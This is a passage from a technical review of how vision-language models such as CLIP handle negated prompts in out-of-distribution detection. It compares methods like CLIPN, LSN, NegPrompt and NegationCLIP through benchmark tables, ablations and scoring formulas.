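| LoCoOp | 16,000 | 93.52% | 28.66% |
| NegPrompt | 16,000 | 94.81% | 23.01% |
| NegPrompt, 100 classes | 1,600 | 93.76% | 25.86% |

LoCoOp is another prompt-learning method, which also uses local features of the ID images. The 38.94% for CoOp is the average of the paper's four individual results. Li and colleagues print this average as 51.68% and therefore claim an improvement of about 28 points over CoOp, but the real difference is 16 points.

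NegPrompt has the best figures in the table, but it beats NegLabel by only 2.4 points of FPR95, and NegLabel needs no images. The comparison is also uneven, because Li and colleagues built NegPrompt on a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B but copied many of the other methods' figures from other papers.

Templates learned from the first 100 classes also work for class lists that include vehicles and furniture, even though the first 100 classes in ImageNet's usual order are all animals. FPR95 rises by less than 3 points, compared with more than 6 for CoOp and 8 for LoCoOp. Accuracy on the ID classes falls only slightly, from 72.1% to 71.9%.

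Li and colleagues also ran four tests in which the ID and OOD classes both came from ImageNet. NegPrompt had the lowest average FPR95, 8.18%, compared with 13.53% for CLIPN and 25.83% for MCM. The test most relevant to lookalikes uses 30 breeds of hunting dog as the ID classes and 55 other four-legged animals as the OOD classes, so "not this breed" prompts ought to help most there. NegPrompt's FPR95 on this test was 7.60% and MCM's was 56.40%, but MaxLogit, which takes the highest class score without a softmax and uses no negative prompts, reached 8.69%, about one point worse than NegPrompt.

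### A much worse figure for the same method

Zhu and colleagues list NegPrompt with an AUROC of 90.57% and an FPR95 of 37.34% on ImageNet-1k. That FPR95 is 14 points worse than the one in the original paper. They state that they took competing results from the original papers, so the discrepancy has no obvious explanation. A rerun with different CLIP weights or fewer training images might produce it. NegPrompt's lead over CLIPN is therefore uncertain, since an FPR95 of 37.34% would put it behind.

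They also tested how well learned prompts carry over to different class lists. They took detectors trained on ImageNet and gave them the class names of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and four fine-grained collections, without further training. The table shows FPR95.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fine-grained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 14.28% | 54.54% | 68.72% |
| NegLabel | 12.15% | 54.05% | 41.28% |
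| NegPrompt | 29.21% | 63.44% | 68.32% |

NegPrompt made twice as many errors on CIFAR-10 as MCM, which had no training. The templates thus seem to transfer to new class names within ImageNet but not reliably to other kinds of image. Part of the gap may be unrelated to negation, because LoCoOp, which has no negative prompts, also did worse than MCM on both CIFAR lists. When the classes stayed the same but the style changed, to sketches for example, NegPrompt had a lower average FPR95 than MCM (65.30% versus 70.84%) but also a lower AUROC (75.53% versus 79.68%).

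### Describing what a class lacks

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) returns to negative prompts that people can read. Its method, PNPS, uses a large language model to list visible features that distinguish, for example, a tiger from similar classes such as wolf, bear, leopard and lion. One such feature is striped fur, which gives a positive prompt, "a photo of a tiger, which has striped fur", and a negative prompt for each of the other classes, such as "a photo of a wolf, which has no striped fur".

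These negative prompts have the opposite role to those in LSN. A wolf photograph should match its own class's negative prompt well, because the prompt correctly describes a wolf as lacking a feature of the tiger. If each class in a group of five similar classes has N features, each class gets N positive and 4N negative prompts.

Because of CLIP's affirmation bias, "no striped fur" may move the wolf's prompt closer to tigers. He et al. acknowledge that the text encoder may not convey the "no", so they train a matrix on labelled ID images to transform the text embeddings, along with another for the image embeddings. For a wolf photograph, one of the losses compares the wolf prompt that denies a tiger feature with a tiger prompt that denies a wolf feature, and is lower when the photograph matches the wolf prompt better. But the two prompts also name different animals, so a model can get this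 comparison right by matching the photograph to the word "wolf" alone.

The prompts don't take part in the final decision either. During training, a graph neural network connects the image's patches with the prompts most similar to them and passes information between the two. The network then learns to classify the image from the patches alone. At test time, it sees only the image's patches, and the detector computes an energy score from the class outputs f₁, …, f_K:

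E = −T × log[exp(f₁/T) + … + exp(f_K/T)]

T is a temperature. The energy is low when at least one class output is high, so a low value indicates an ID image. PNPS never compares a test image with a negated text, so the negative prompts can help only through what the image network learned from them.

With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, He and colleagues report these FPR95 values for CLIPN, NegPrompt and the version of PNPS that takes its features from GPT-4o:

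| OOD set | CLIPN | NegPrompt | PNPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.67% | 49.96% | 49.75% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 71.72% | 30.99% | 19.92% |
| Textures | 37.74% | 24.13% | 18.83% |
| Places365 | 51.06% | 44.31% | 30.23% |

PNPS also has the best average AUROC, at 93.80%, compared with 90.55% for NegPrompt and 88.76% for CLIPN. Its gains come almost entirely from OOD images that look very different from those in CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, whose animals and vehicles resemble the ID classes, all three methods wrongly accept about half of the OOD images as ID, even though PNPS and NegPrompt are trained on labelled ID images and CLIPN is not.

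Without the graph network, using only the trained prompts and MCM's score, PNPS did slightly worse than CLIPN, so most of its advantage depends on the network. He and colleagues credit the network with passing on what the prompts have learned, but its gain over the prompts alone could also come from training an image classifier on labelled data. Separating the two effects would require training the same network without negative prompts. In one experiment they did remove the negative prompts, and performance dropped more than it did without the positive ones. This supports some role for the negative prompts. However, there are several times as many of them, and they also name the correct class, so the drop doesn't show that the negation matters.

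### From negative prompts to negative labels

Zhu and colleagues adjust the finished text embeddings instead of learning prompts. Their method, KR-NFT, starts from NegLabel's 10,000 negative labels. It multiplies each entry of an embedding by one learned number and adds another, with separate sets of numbers for ID names and negative labels. A small network adjusts these numbers slightly for each image. The text encoder doesn't have to run again, so this takes far less computation than adapting the prompts themselves.

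KR-NFT uses four labelled images per class. It takes 256 random crops of each image and keeps the 32 that match the class name best and the 32 that match it worst. The worst-matching crops, which often show only background, stand in for OOD images. One loss raises the correct class's share of a softmax over the ID names and negative labels, which penalises negative texts that match ID images well. A second loss lowers the ID classes' share for the worst-matching crops. A third keeps the adjusted embeddings close to the originals, to preserve what CLIP learned in pretraining.

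On ImageNet-1k, KR-NFT has an AUROC of 95.09% and an FPR95 of 22.79%, slightly better than NegPrompt's published figures, with a quarter of the labelled images. FPR95 drops to 19.08% without the loss that preserves the original embeddings, but that loss helps on other class lists. In the test with CIFAR-10 names, KR-NFT had an FPR95 of 11.41%, compared with 27.33% for the negative prompt tuning that Zhu and colleagues implemented as a baseline.

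However, the labelled images add only a little to NegLabel. FPR95 falls by 2.6 points on the standard ImageNet test and by 0.94 points (from 68.18% to 67.24%) on OOD images closer in meaning to ImageNet's classes.

Several detectors from 2026 also look for better negative labels or better ways to use them. *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the test images to choose new negative texts while the detector is running, and uses no labelled ID images. It reports a 45.98% reduction in FPR95 on ImageNet-1k compared with strong negative-label methods. This is presumably a relative figure, since NegLabel's FPR95 is only 25.40%. *NegAS* learns prompts by training them against negative labels, without negated text, and discards part of the training machinery before use so that detection takes no longer. *Respecting Modality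 Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses fixed prompts for both ID names and negative labels, but reports better detection when it replaces them with prompts learned by another method, LAPT.

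## Whether the detection gains come from negation

CLIPN, LSN and NegPrompt all beat MCM, and all three use texts intended to mean something like "not a dog". But a detector can improve for reasons unrelated to negation, such as extra training data. The scoring formulas show the most a "not" text could contribute. Ablations, which remove or replace one part of a method at a time, give some idea of what the detectors learned.

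### What a perfect opposite would add

A "no dog" vector that points in exactly the opposite direction from "dog" gives a detector no new information, because an image whose cosine similarity with "dog" is s has a cosine similarity of −s with "no dog".

The same is true of CLIPN's "no" probability, which compares the two texts in a softmax. With −s as the second cosine, it becomes:

q = exp(−s/τ) / [exp(s/τ) + exp(−s/τ)] = 1 / [1 + exp(2s/τ)]

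Here, q is the sigmoid of −2s/τ, so it depends on the image only through s. *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* doesn't discuss this case, but the result follows from the paper's formula. Competing-to-win scores an image by 1 − q for its best class, so it would rank images by their highest cosine, as MaxLogit already does without any negated text.

The trained CLIPN differs from this extreme case. On ImageNet-1k, competing-to-win has an FPR95 of 38.59%, compared with the 52.49% that Wang and colleagues measured for MaxLogit. But its AUROC is also lower, at 86.35% compared with 88.82%. The "no" texts therefore contain more than the reverse of the class texts, but using them this way makes the overall ranking worse.

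### Gains that need no negation

A "no" text can help even if it has the same cosine with every image, and so works only as a fixed cutoff, because it restores the absolute similarity that softmax discards. Suppose "no cat" has a cosine of 0.25 with every image and τ = 0.01. The tiger's original cosine with "cat" is 0.27, which gives a "no" probability of 12%. If all its class cosines drop by 0.1, the "no" probability rises to 99.97%, while its MCM score stays the same.

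Negation prompts can also give each class its own cutoff, whereas MaxLogit applies one cutoff to all classes. Suppose photographs of dogs typically have a cosine of 0.30 with "dog", but photographs of hay only 0.24 with "hay". A single cutoff of 0.27 would reject most of the hay. A "no dog" text with a constant cosine of 0.27 and a "no hay" text with a constant cosine of 0.21 would put each cutoff 0.03 below the typical cosine for its class.

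To do more than set cutoffs, the "no cat" vector needs a part at right angles to "cat". Suppose it is 0.8 times the "cat" vector plus 0.6 times a unit vector u at right angles to "cat". Its cosine with an image is 0.8 times the image's cosine with "cat" plus 0.6 times its cosine with u, so all the new information comes from u. The blurred cat from the earlier example has a cosine of 0.26 with "cat" and the tiger has 0.27, so "cat" alone ranks them in the wrong order. If their cosines with u are 0.05 and 0.10, their cosines with "no cat" are 0.238 and 0.276, and the "no" probability is 10% for the blurred cat and 65% for the tiger.

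The vector u might represent stripes or wild animals. It can't represent a lack of similarity to "cat", because it is at right angles to the "cat" vector. A useful "no cat" text therefore works partly like the negative label "tiger". Negation would differ in how the vector is produced, since an encoder that has learned "not" should be able to produce a useful vector from any class name, including names that never appeared in its training.

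### CLIPN's losses and its "no" words

The next table gives AUROC averaged over the four usual OOD sets, with ImageNet-1k as the class list. All the CLIPN versions use agreeing-to-differ.

| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 88.8% |
| CLIPN, learned "no" vectors, image-text loss only | 91.0% |
| CLIPN, handwritten "no" texts | 91.5% |
| CLIPN, learned "no" vectors, both losses | 93.1% |

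The text semantic-opposite loss accounts for about half of CLIPN's lead over MaxLogit. This is surprising because the loss pushes each "no" text towards the exact opposite of the plain text, and if it reached its minimum, competing-to-win should perform no better than MaxLogit. The loss may help because the "no" encoder starts as a copy of the ordinary one, so "no dog" is initially very close to "dog" and has to move away before it can be useful. Wang and colleagues didn't train a version with this loss alone.

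English negation doesn't seem to be necessary. The learned vectors, which contain no words, beat templates such as "a photo without {caption}" by 1.6 points on average, and by 5.3 points with competing-to-win. With agreeing-to-differ, the handwritten texts do better only on Textures (92.15% compared with 90.93%). But training adjusts the encoder in both versions, so the encoder could learn to treat "without" as an arbitrary marker for the second set of texts. Training the "no" encoder on captions that begin with "a photo of" would test this, and if that worked as well, the negation words would contribute nothing.

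Wang and colleagues repeated their test on CIFAR-10's dog images with CLIPN, and this time the similarities to the four kinds of text separated. They describe the similarity to "no" cat as low, but presumably mean "no" dog, since a dog image should match "no" cat. Negation requires dog images to have low similarity to "no" dog, but a vector that simply points away from "dog" would also produce this result.

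None of these ablations separates the effect of the "no" texts from that of the additional training on CC3M. A suitable control would be to train a second text encoder on the same captions with the ordinary contrastive loss, then combine its scores with those of the original encoder.

### Negative prompts without a class name

LSN's ablations include better controls. Nie and colleagues ran them on ImageNet-100 with CoCoOp prompts.

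| Prompts | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative | 98.05% | 8.56% |
| Positive and negative, without the diversity term | 97.73% | 10.73% |
| Negative only | 96.73% | 14.58% |
| Positive only | 97.06% | 14.86% |
| Three positive prompts | 97.04% | 15.21% |

Adding negative prompts lowers FPR95 by more than 6 points, whereas adding more positive prompts doesn't lower it at all. This is good evidence that the negative prompts contribute something that extra positive prompts don't. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the negative prompts also have more trainable vectors (16 instead of 4), a different training temperature and a separate set of vectors for each class.

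A second set of ablations varied whether the classes shared their trainable vectors and whether the prompt included the class name. The table shows FPR95.

| Prompt | With class name | Without class name |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, shared vectors | 14.86% | not given |
| Positive, separate vectors for each class | 16.61% | 23.22% |
| Negative, shared vectors | 81.27% | not given |
| Negative, separate vectors for each class | 21.94% | 22.48% |

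The 21.94% is worse than the 14.58% for negative prompts in the previous table, perhaps because these tests used one negative prompt per class instead of three.

Removing the class name from the negative prompts lowers performance by only half a point. A prompt without the word "dog" can't apply "not" to "dog", so nearly everything it contains about the class must come from the labelled photographs. Nie and colleagues similarly conclude that the trained vectors have to carry the negative features because the class name can't.

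The word "not" is the same whatever noun follows it, so the version closest to real negation is a single set of vectors that works with every class name. This is the version that fails, accepting 81.27% of OOD images as in-distribution when trained with LSN's loss.

LSN's loss is CoOp's with the cosines negated. Negating an image's cosine with a vector n gives its cosine with −n, so training negative prompts is the same as training ordinary class vectors with CoOp's loss, except that the text encoder has to produce the opposites of those vectors. This suggests that, without class names, the separate prompts learn a second image classifier instead of negation.

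The results on individual OOD sets are consistent with positive and negative prompts making different mistakes. Positive prompts alone do better on scenes, with an FPR95 of 14.28% on SUN compared with 20.48% for negative prompts. Negative prompts alone do better on plants, with 5.16% on iNaturalist compared with 11.76%. Combining the two does better than either alone on all four sets, as expected if their mistakes differ. Extra positive prompts may not help because they make much the same mistakes as the first.

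Nie and colleagues also compared LSN with DualCoOp, a method for recognising several objects in one image. They describe its negative prompts as class-specific thresholds for the positive ones. With a ResNet-50 image encoder on ImageNet-100, MCM had an FPR95 of 41.21%, DualCoOp 23.47% and LSN 19.70%. Thresholds combined with labelled training images can therefore account for most of LSN's gain over MCM, although LSN's FPR95 is still almost 4 points lower than DualCoOp's.

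LSN's negative prompts also help with BLIP, another image-text model, where adding them to CoOp lowered FPR95 from 39.33% to 32.29%.

### Why shared templates work in NegPrompt

NegPrompt uses the same two negative templates for every class, and they still work reasonably well for ImageNet classes whose images were not used in training. NegPrompt and LSN train their prompts to do different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict LSN's 81.27%.

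LSN's loss requires a photograph of a cat to match "not a cat" less closely than "not a dog". A template shared by all classes can achieve this only by reversing the order in which the class names match the image. CLIP's text encoder makes that difficult because the noun dominates the embedding. Alshehri and colleagues found that "no dog" ranks photographs almost exactly as "dog" does. If the class name had no effect on the embedding, all the negative prompts would have the same embedding, and the loss for 100 classes would be log 100, or about 4.6, the same as for guessing.

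NegPrompt's main loss is lowest when all the negative prompts match an ID image equally well. A template reaches this minimum if the class name has no effect on its text embedding. It would then work like the generic text "an unrelated object", which competes with the class texts whatever classes are listed. Such a template would transfer easily to new class names, so successful transfer doesn't show that NegPrompt has learned negation.

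The real templates probably don't ignore the class name completely. One of the other losses keeps each negative prompt close to the positive prompt for the same class, and when Li and colleagues removed it, FPR95 rose from 23.01% to 27.06%. Removing the loss that keeps the two templates apart raised FPR95 to 26.53%. They didn't report results without the main loss or without class names in the negative templates. Removing the class names would test the generic-text explanation directly.

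NegPrompt keeps CoOp's positive prompts frozen and adds negative ones, so comparing the two methods nearly isolates the effect of the negative prompts. On ImageNet-1k, the negative prompts lower FPR95 by 16 points in the original paper. Zhu and colleagues list a much higher FPR95 for NegPrompt, and if that figure is right, the reduction is less than 2 points.

### Different CLIP weights

CLIPN uses weights trained on LAION-2B, but the MCM figures copied into its main comparison probably come from OpenAI's original CLIP. Part of CLIPN's 11.64-point lead in FPR95 could therefore come from the difference in weights.

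Lee and colleagues tested one detector with both sets of weights. The detector uses MCM's score but adds as many OOD texts to the softmax as there are ID classes. These texts include "an unrelated object" and "a random scene with no known objects", which contains a negation.

| Detector | Weights | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | Probably OpenAI | 90.76% | 42.74% |
| MCM with OOD texts | OpenAI | 92.62% | 32.87% |
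| MCM with OOD texts | LAION-2B | 90.84% | 36.25% |
| CLIPN | LAION-2B | 93.10% | 31.10% |

This detector's FPR95 was 3.4 points higher (worse) with the LAION-2B weights. If they have a similar effect on MCM, the mismatch makes CLIPN's lead look smaller than it is.

The effect of the weights may depend on the score, however. Using the highest cosine alone gave CLIP an FPR95 of 69.08% in the MCM tests but 52.49% in Wang and colleagues' tests. Differences in the prompts could explain some of the gap, but absolute cosines may also be more informative with the LAION-2B weights. CLIPN relies on absolute cosines, so it could benefit from these weights even if MCM does not. Running MCM on CLIPN's backbone would settle the question.

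The table also shows that extra texts help even without training. Adding fixed OOD texts to MCM lowers FPR95 by about 10 points, nearly as much as CLIPN does. With the LAION-2B weights, CLIPN is still better than the fixed texts by about 5 points of FPR95 and 2 points of AUROC, so its training seems to produce more useful texts.

### Negative labels as a rival

NegLabel shows that these extra texts don't need the word "not". Without any training, it beats CLIPN on ImageNet-1k by about 6 points of FPR95 and 1 point of AUROC. These figures come from separate papers and may involve different weights, so the gap is only a rough comparison of the two ideas. A matched test would give the same CLIP model 1,000 "no" texts in one run and 1,000 ordinary nouns in another.

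NegLabel's weak point is how it chooses words. In *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that words far from the class names can still be related to the classes. Any related words that are selected lower the scores of ID images. Their method starts from a large sample of words and assumes that a certain share of them describe ID classes. It estimates those words' contribution from slightly altered versions of the class embeddings, then subtracts it from the total.

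Extra texts can also hurt detection. Lee and colleagues found that adding "a photo of a pet" as an OOD text made detection much worse when the ID classes were cat and dog breeds, because the text also describes the ID images. An untrained "not a husky" might have a similar effect, since CLIP places it close to "husky". The training in CLIPN and NegPrompt may help mainly by moving such texts away from the ID images.

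### Results on similar classes

Negation should help most when unfamiliar images resemble a listed class. Li and colleagues' four tests within ImageNet are useful for checking this because the researchers apparently ran all the detectors themselves on LAION-2B weights. The figures are averages over the four tests.

| Detector | Negative texts? | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | No | 93.77% | 25.83% |
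| CLIPN | Yes | 96.50% | 13.53% |
| Energy | No | 97.02% | 11.68% |
| MaxLogit | No | 97.06% | 11.55% |
| NegPrompt | Yes | 97.96% | 8.18% |

On these four tests, which have between 30 and 151 ID classes, CLIPN roughly halves MCM's FPR95, but MaxLogit and the energy score do slightly better than CLIPN without negation or training. Both scores use the absolute cosines that softmax discards, so this information alone is enough to explain CLIPN's lead over MCM here. It isn't enough on the much longer full ImageNet-1k list, where MaxLogit's FPR95 is 21 points higher than CLIPN's.

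NegPrompt's lead over MaxLogit comes almost entirely from one test, which divides a mixture of common classes into 151 ID and 164 OOD classes. Its FPR95 there is 22.89%, compared with 34.34% for MaxLogit and 36.85% for CLIPN. On the other three tests, NegPrompt and MaxLogit are within about one point of each other. Unlike MaxLogit, NegPrompt trains on labelled images. CoOp does too, but Li and colleagues scored it with MCM's softmax. Scoring CoOp's prompts with MaxLogit would show how much of NegPrompt's advantage remains when both methods use labelled images and absolute cosines.

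Small differences in this comparison are unreliable, because at least one published figure must be wrong. On the test with the first 100 ImageNet classes as ID, LoCoOp's published AUROC is 98.83% and its published FPR95 is 41.44%. An FPR95 of 41.44% means that 41.44% of the OOD images score higher than all of the lowest-scoring 5% of ID images, so the AUROC can't exceed about 97.9%.

Nie and colleagues divided several smaller collections into ID and OOD classes. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95.

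| Collection | ID / OOD classes | CoCoOp | LSN with CoCoOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 93.82% / 38.16% | 95.17% / 27.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 / 80 | 85.03% / 69.38% | 86.32% / 51.27% |
| TinyImageNet | 20 / 180 | 87.42% / 66.56% | 88.32% / 56.83% |

LSN's negative prompts lower FPR95 by 10 to 18 points but raise AUROC by only about one point. FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID images, which determine the threshold, whereas AUROC counts all ID images equally. The negative prompts therefore seem to help mainly with unusual ID images, such as the blurred cat, and to change the rest of the ranking much less. A second classifier trained on the same photographs could have a similar effect.

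The CLIPN, LSN and NegPrompt papers don't include tests on NINCO or SSB-hard. MCM has a high error rate on SSB-hard, so a detector that could really apply "not a cat" to a similar animal would have plenty of room to improve on it.

### When correct negation lowers the score

On Places, a detector that applied "there is no hay in this picture" correctly could get a worse score. The test counts every rejection as correct, but 59.5% of the images that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked contain objects from ImageNet classes. CLIPN accepts only 33.45% of the images in Places, and NegPrompt 27.60%. If the checked sample is representative, CLIPN rejects at least 26 of every 100 Places images even though they contain an ImageNet object, and NegPrompt at least 31.

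## Whether negation-aware training generalises

Detection scores alone don't show whether CLIPN or NegPrompt has learned negation. Other researchers have trained CLIP for general use on negated captions and tested it directly on negation. If this training teaches the meaning of "not", the model should also handle negated texts that differ from its training captions, including the prompt "not a cat" in an out-of-distribution detector.

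### ConCLIP and captions that are always false

Singh and colleagues (2024) built CC-Neg, a dataset that pairs each image with a true caption and a second caption that negates an object in the image. For a photograph of a dog on a beach, the second caption might be "no dog on a beach". They trained a model, ConCLIP, on 188,000 of these images, using a loss that lowers the similarity between an image and its negated caption.

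*Omni-NegCLIP* describes a later model with the same aim, which has a separate loss term for it. If s is an image's cosine with its true caption and n its cosine with the negated one, the term is:

L = −log( exp(s/τ) / [exp(s/τ) + exp(n/τ)] )

With cosines of 0.30 and 0.29 and τ = 0.01, the loss is 0.31. Lowering the second cosine to 0.20 reduces it to 0.00005.

On CC-Neg, ConCLIP picks the true caption for 99.70% of images, compared with 65.70% for ordinary CLIP with the same ViT-B/32 encoder. But the negated caption is always the false one, so a model can get every item right by avoiding captions with a negation word. In *Know "No" Better*, Park and colleagues object that a model can beat image-text models on such a test without seeing the images. The same shortcut works during training, because the model can also keep the loss low by moving every negated caption to one place far from all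 images.

ConCLIP seems to have learned this shortcut. Alhamoud and colleagues wrote 24 affirmative and 24 negated captions for each of several objects and projected the embeddings onto their main directions of variation. ConCLIP separated affirmative captions from negated ones, but put the negated captions for all objects near a single point. Ordinary CLIP separated the objects but mixed "dog" with "no dog". A text-only sentence encoder separated the captions both by object and by whether they were negated.

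A projection can hide smaller differences, but the collapse also affects search results. When Sammani and colleagues used ConCLIP to search for a kitchen with no fridge, it returned pictures of a toilet.

On NegBench's four-way questions, where guessing would give 25%, ConCLIP does no better overall than ordinary CLIP:

| Model | COCO | VOC2007 | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 16.3% | 14.5% | 18.2% |
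| ConCLIP | 15.2% | 20.4% | 11.1% |
| NegCLIP | 10.2% | 8.5% | 17.0% |

When all the options followed fixed templates, ConCLIP scored higher than any other model on questions whose correct option had the form "A but not B". But it scored 0% on both sets of photographs when the correct option was affirmative, so it had learned to prefer a sentence pattern.

In retrieval on the synthetic pairs, adding a negated clause lowered recall@5 by 18.0 points for ConCLIP and by 23.0 points for NegCLIP, the largest drop among the five models tested. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained NegCLIP mainly on captions with rearranged words, so its poor results are less surprising.

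A collapsed model, which gives "not a cat" and "not a dog" nearly the same embedding, might still improve OOD detection. Either prompt then works like the generic text "an unrelated object", and fixed texts of that kind already help MCM. A good detection score could therefore come from a model that fails at negation.

### Training on millions of negated captions

Alhamoud and colleagues blame ConCLIP's failure on its narrow training captions, and tried a much larger and more varied set. They started with about 10 million captioned images from CC12M. For each image, LLaMA 3.1 named objects mentioned in the caption and related objects that were probably missing, and an object detector checked both lists. LLaMA then wrote two kinds of training text:

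- CC12M-NegCap has three captions per image, about 30 million in total, which add an absent object to the original description.
- CC12M-NegMCQ has four captions per image, about 40 million in total, of which one is true and three are false.

The first set uses CLIP's ordinary contrastive loss. The second uses a multiple-choice loss, which applies a softmax over an image's four captions with the true caption as the target. The combined loss is α times the contrastive loss plus (1 − α) times the multiple-choice loss.

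The next table shows the results for OpenAI's CLIP, including a control that Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned on CC12M's original captions. The recall figures are for COCO.

| Fine-tuning texts | Recall@5, ordinary | Recall@5, negated | Four-way, COCO | Four-way, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 48.0% | 16.3% | 20.1% |
| Original captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 11.2% | 16.9% |
| Negated captions | 58.5% | 57.8% | 14.7% | 20.1% |
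| Negated captions and four-way sets | 54.2% | 51.9% | 46.9% | 35.6% |

The paper's reported 10% increase in recall on negated queries is the rise from 48.0% to 57.8%. Training on the original captions produces two thirds of that rise, so adding negation to the captions contributes only 3.3 points. Training on the negated captions nearly closes the gap between ordinary and negated queries, but a model that ignored the negated clause would also have no gap.

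Different versions of the paper give the gain on four-way questions as either 28% or 40%. The 40% figure is a best case, from NegCLIP, which rose from 10.2% to 51.0% on COCO after the same training. OpenAI's CLIP gained 30.6 points on COCO. On video, CLIP gained 15.5 points and NegCLIP gained 21.3, so the four gains average 27 points. The 28% figure probably comes from a different version of the questions, on which OpenAI's CLIP starts at 39% on COCO instead of 16.3% and so has less room to improve.

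After training on thirty million negated captions, CLIP still scored below chance on the four-way questions until the multiple-choice loss was added. This fits the explanation that contrastive training rarely forces CLIP to attend to "no", whereas the multiple-choice loss always compares the true caption with three close alternatives.

But the multiple-choice loss also trains CLIP on the test's format. Both the training sets and the test questions offer one true caption and three false ones, name plausible absent objects, and use wording from LLaMA 3.1. The images come from different collections, so the result shows that the skill carries over to new photographs, but it gives little evidence about other wordings or tasks. A useful control would train CLIP on four-way sets without negations, in which the false captions name the wrong objects.

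This gain can come with lower recall. The table's last row uses α = 0.99, which gives the multiple-choice loss a weight of only 1%. Training with the multiple-choice loss alone raises accuracy on the COCO questions to 61.0% but lowers ordinary recall to 33.9%, below the original model's 54.8%. On video, even the 1% weight lowered recall on negated queries from 45.8% to 43.9%.

### NegationCLIP and its control

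Park and colleagues trained NegationCLIP on a much smaller set of 229,000 image-text pairs. For 147,000 of them, a language model read a COCO caption and named an object likely to be in the picture. After a multimodal model confirmed that the object was missing, the language model added to the caption that it was absent. The other 82,000 pairs came from questions about images where the answer was "no". As well as objects, these pairs cover actions and attributes, such as an animal that is not swimming.

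Training updates only the text encoder and uses CLIP's standard loss. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models on the same images with their original captions. Each cell gives accuracy on VALSE's existence task, then on NegRefCOCOg, where guessing would give 50%.

| Backbone | Ordinary CLIP | Original captions | Negated captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 70.97% / 57.73% | 68.35% / 60.45% | 80.15% / 64.09% |
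| ViT-B/16 | 69.48% / 58.64% | 73.97% / 60.91% | 80.52% / 64.32% |
| ViT-L/14 | 66.85% / 57.27% | 74.91% / 60.00% | 79.59% / 62.95% |

The models trained on negated captions scored higher than the controls trained on the original captions in every comparison, by 5 to 12 points on VALSE and 3 to 4 points on NegRefCOCOg. Comparing NegationCLIP with CLIP before this additional training would exaggerate the effect of the negated captions. With ViT-L/14, for example, training on the original captions accounts for nearly two thirds of the improvement on VALSE.

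NegRefCOCOg has only 440 items, so a lead of 3 points is about 13 items, and each score has a margin of about 4.5 points either way from sampling error alone. Chance is a less likely explanation because the lead is in the same direction across backbones, although all the models share test items and training data. NegRefCOCOg also uses COCO photographs, as the training set does.

The choice of absent object matters too. When Park and colleagues negated random objects instead of plausible ones, ViT-B/32's accuracy on VALSE fell from 80.15% to 73.78%. This suggests that a model learning "not a cat" might benefit more from images of tigers than of teapots, but the experiment tested only missing objects.

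A test on CelebA, a collection of face photographs labelled for 40 attributes, is closer to a detector's task. For each attribute, the model chooses between a text that affirms it and one that denies it, such as "wearing glasses" and "not wearing glasses". Park and colleagues average the accuracy on faces with the attribute and the accuracy on faces without it, so a model that always chose the text with "not" would score 50%. The same model would have scored perfectly in Nie and colleagues' count, which included no ID images.

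Ordinary CLIP scored 60.8% on CelebA, ConCLIP 60.6% and NegationCLIP 64.0%. NegationCLIP's 3.2-point gain over ordinary CLIP is evidence of some transfer, because close-up faces look very different from the scenes in COCO. But the gain is small, and Park and colleagues don't report a control with the original captions for this test. They note that subjective attributes such as "attractive" limit how well any model can do.

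The new text encoder also improved systems that use CLIP for other purposes. Park and colleagues put it into Stable Diffusion 1.4 without retraining the image generator. They checked whether pictures for 107 negated prompts showed the right subject and left out what the prompt excluded. The success rate rose from 29.5% to 44.9%, while ConCLIP's encoder lowered it to 24.3%.

NegationCLIP mostly keeps CLIP's ability to classify. Its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 62.02% to 60.97% with ViT-B/32 and rose slightly, from 73.44% to 73.91%, with ViT-L/14. CLIP-bnl, an earlier model fine-tuned to handle negation in video searches, reached only 53.33% with ViT-B/32.

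A detector could avoid even the small loss by using the original text encoder for the class names and NegationCLIP's text encoder only for the negated prompts. This is possible because NegationCLIP leaves the image encoder unchanged. CLIPN already uses two text encoders in this way.

### Two skills that don't transfer to each other

CC-Neg and NegRefCOCOg test different halves of negation. CC-Neg tests whether a model rejects a text that negates something in the image, and NegRefCOCOg tests whether it matches a negated text to the image that fits. *Omni-NegCLIP* compares models on both, here with ViT-B/32:

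| Model | CC-Neg | NegRefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 65.70% | 57.73% |
| ConCLIP | 99.70% | 55.23% |
| NegationCLIP | 66.20% | 63.86% |
| Omni-NegCLIP | 99.60% | 64.55% |
| Omni-NegCLIP without matching to true negated captions | 99.63% | 54.77% |

ConCLIP's training made it slightly worse than ordinary CLIP at matching true negated texts. NegationCLIP gained only half a point on CC-Neg, although it gained between 3 and 4 points with the two larger backbones. *Omni-NegCLIP* states that each model does worse than ordinary CLIP on the task it wasn't built for, but the paper's results show this only for ConCLIP.

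Omni-NegCLIP does well on both tests because it trains on both skills. Each training step combines CC-Neg captions, which the model should reject, with captions about absent objects, which it should match to their images. Without the loss that does this matching, the model still scores above 99% on CC-Neg but falls below ordinary CLIP on NegRefCOCOg (last row of the table). A model can therefore score almost perfectly on CC-Neg without having learned anything useful about true negated texts.

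Another loss pushes an image's plain caption and its negated caption apart, even though both are true. For similarity s between the two captions, it is:

L = max(0, s + 0.9)

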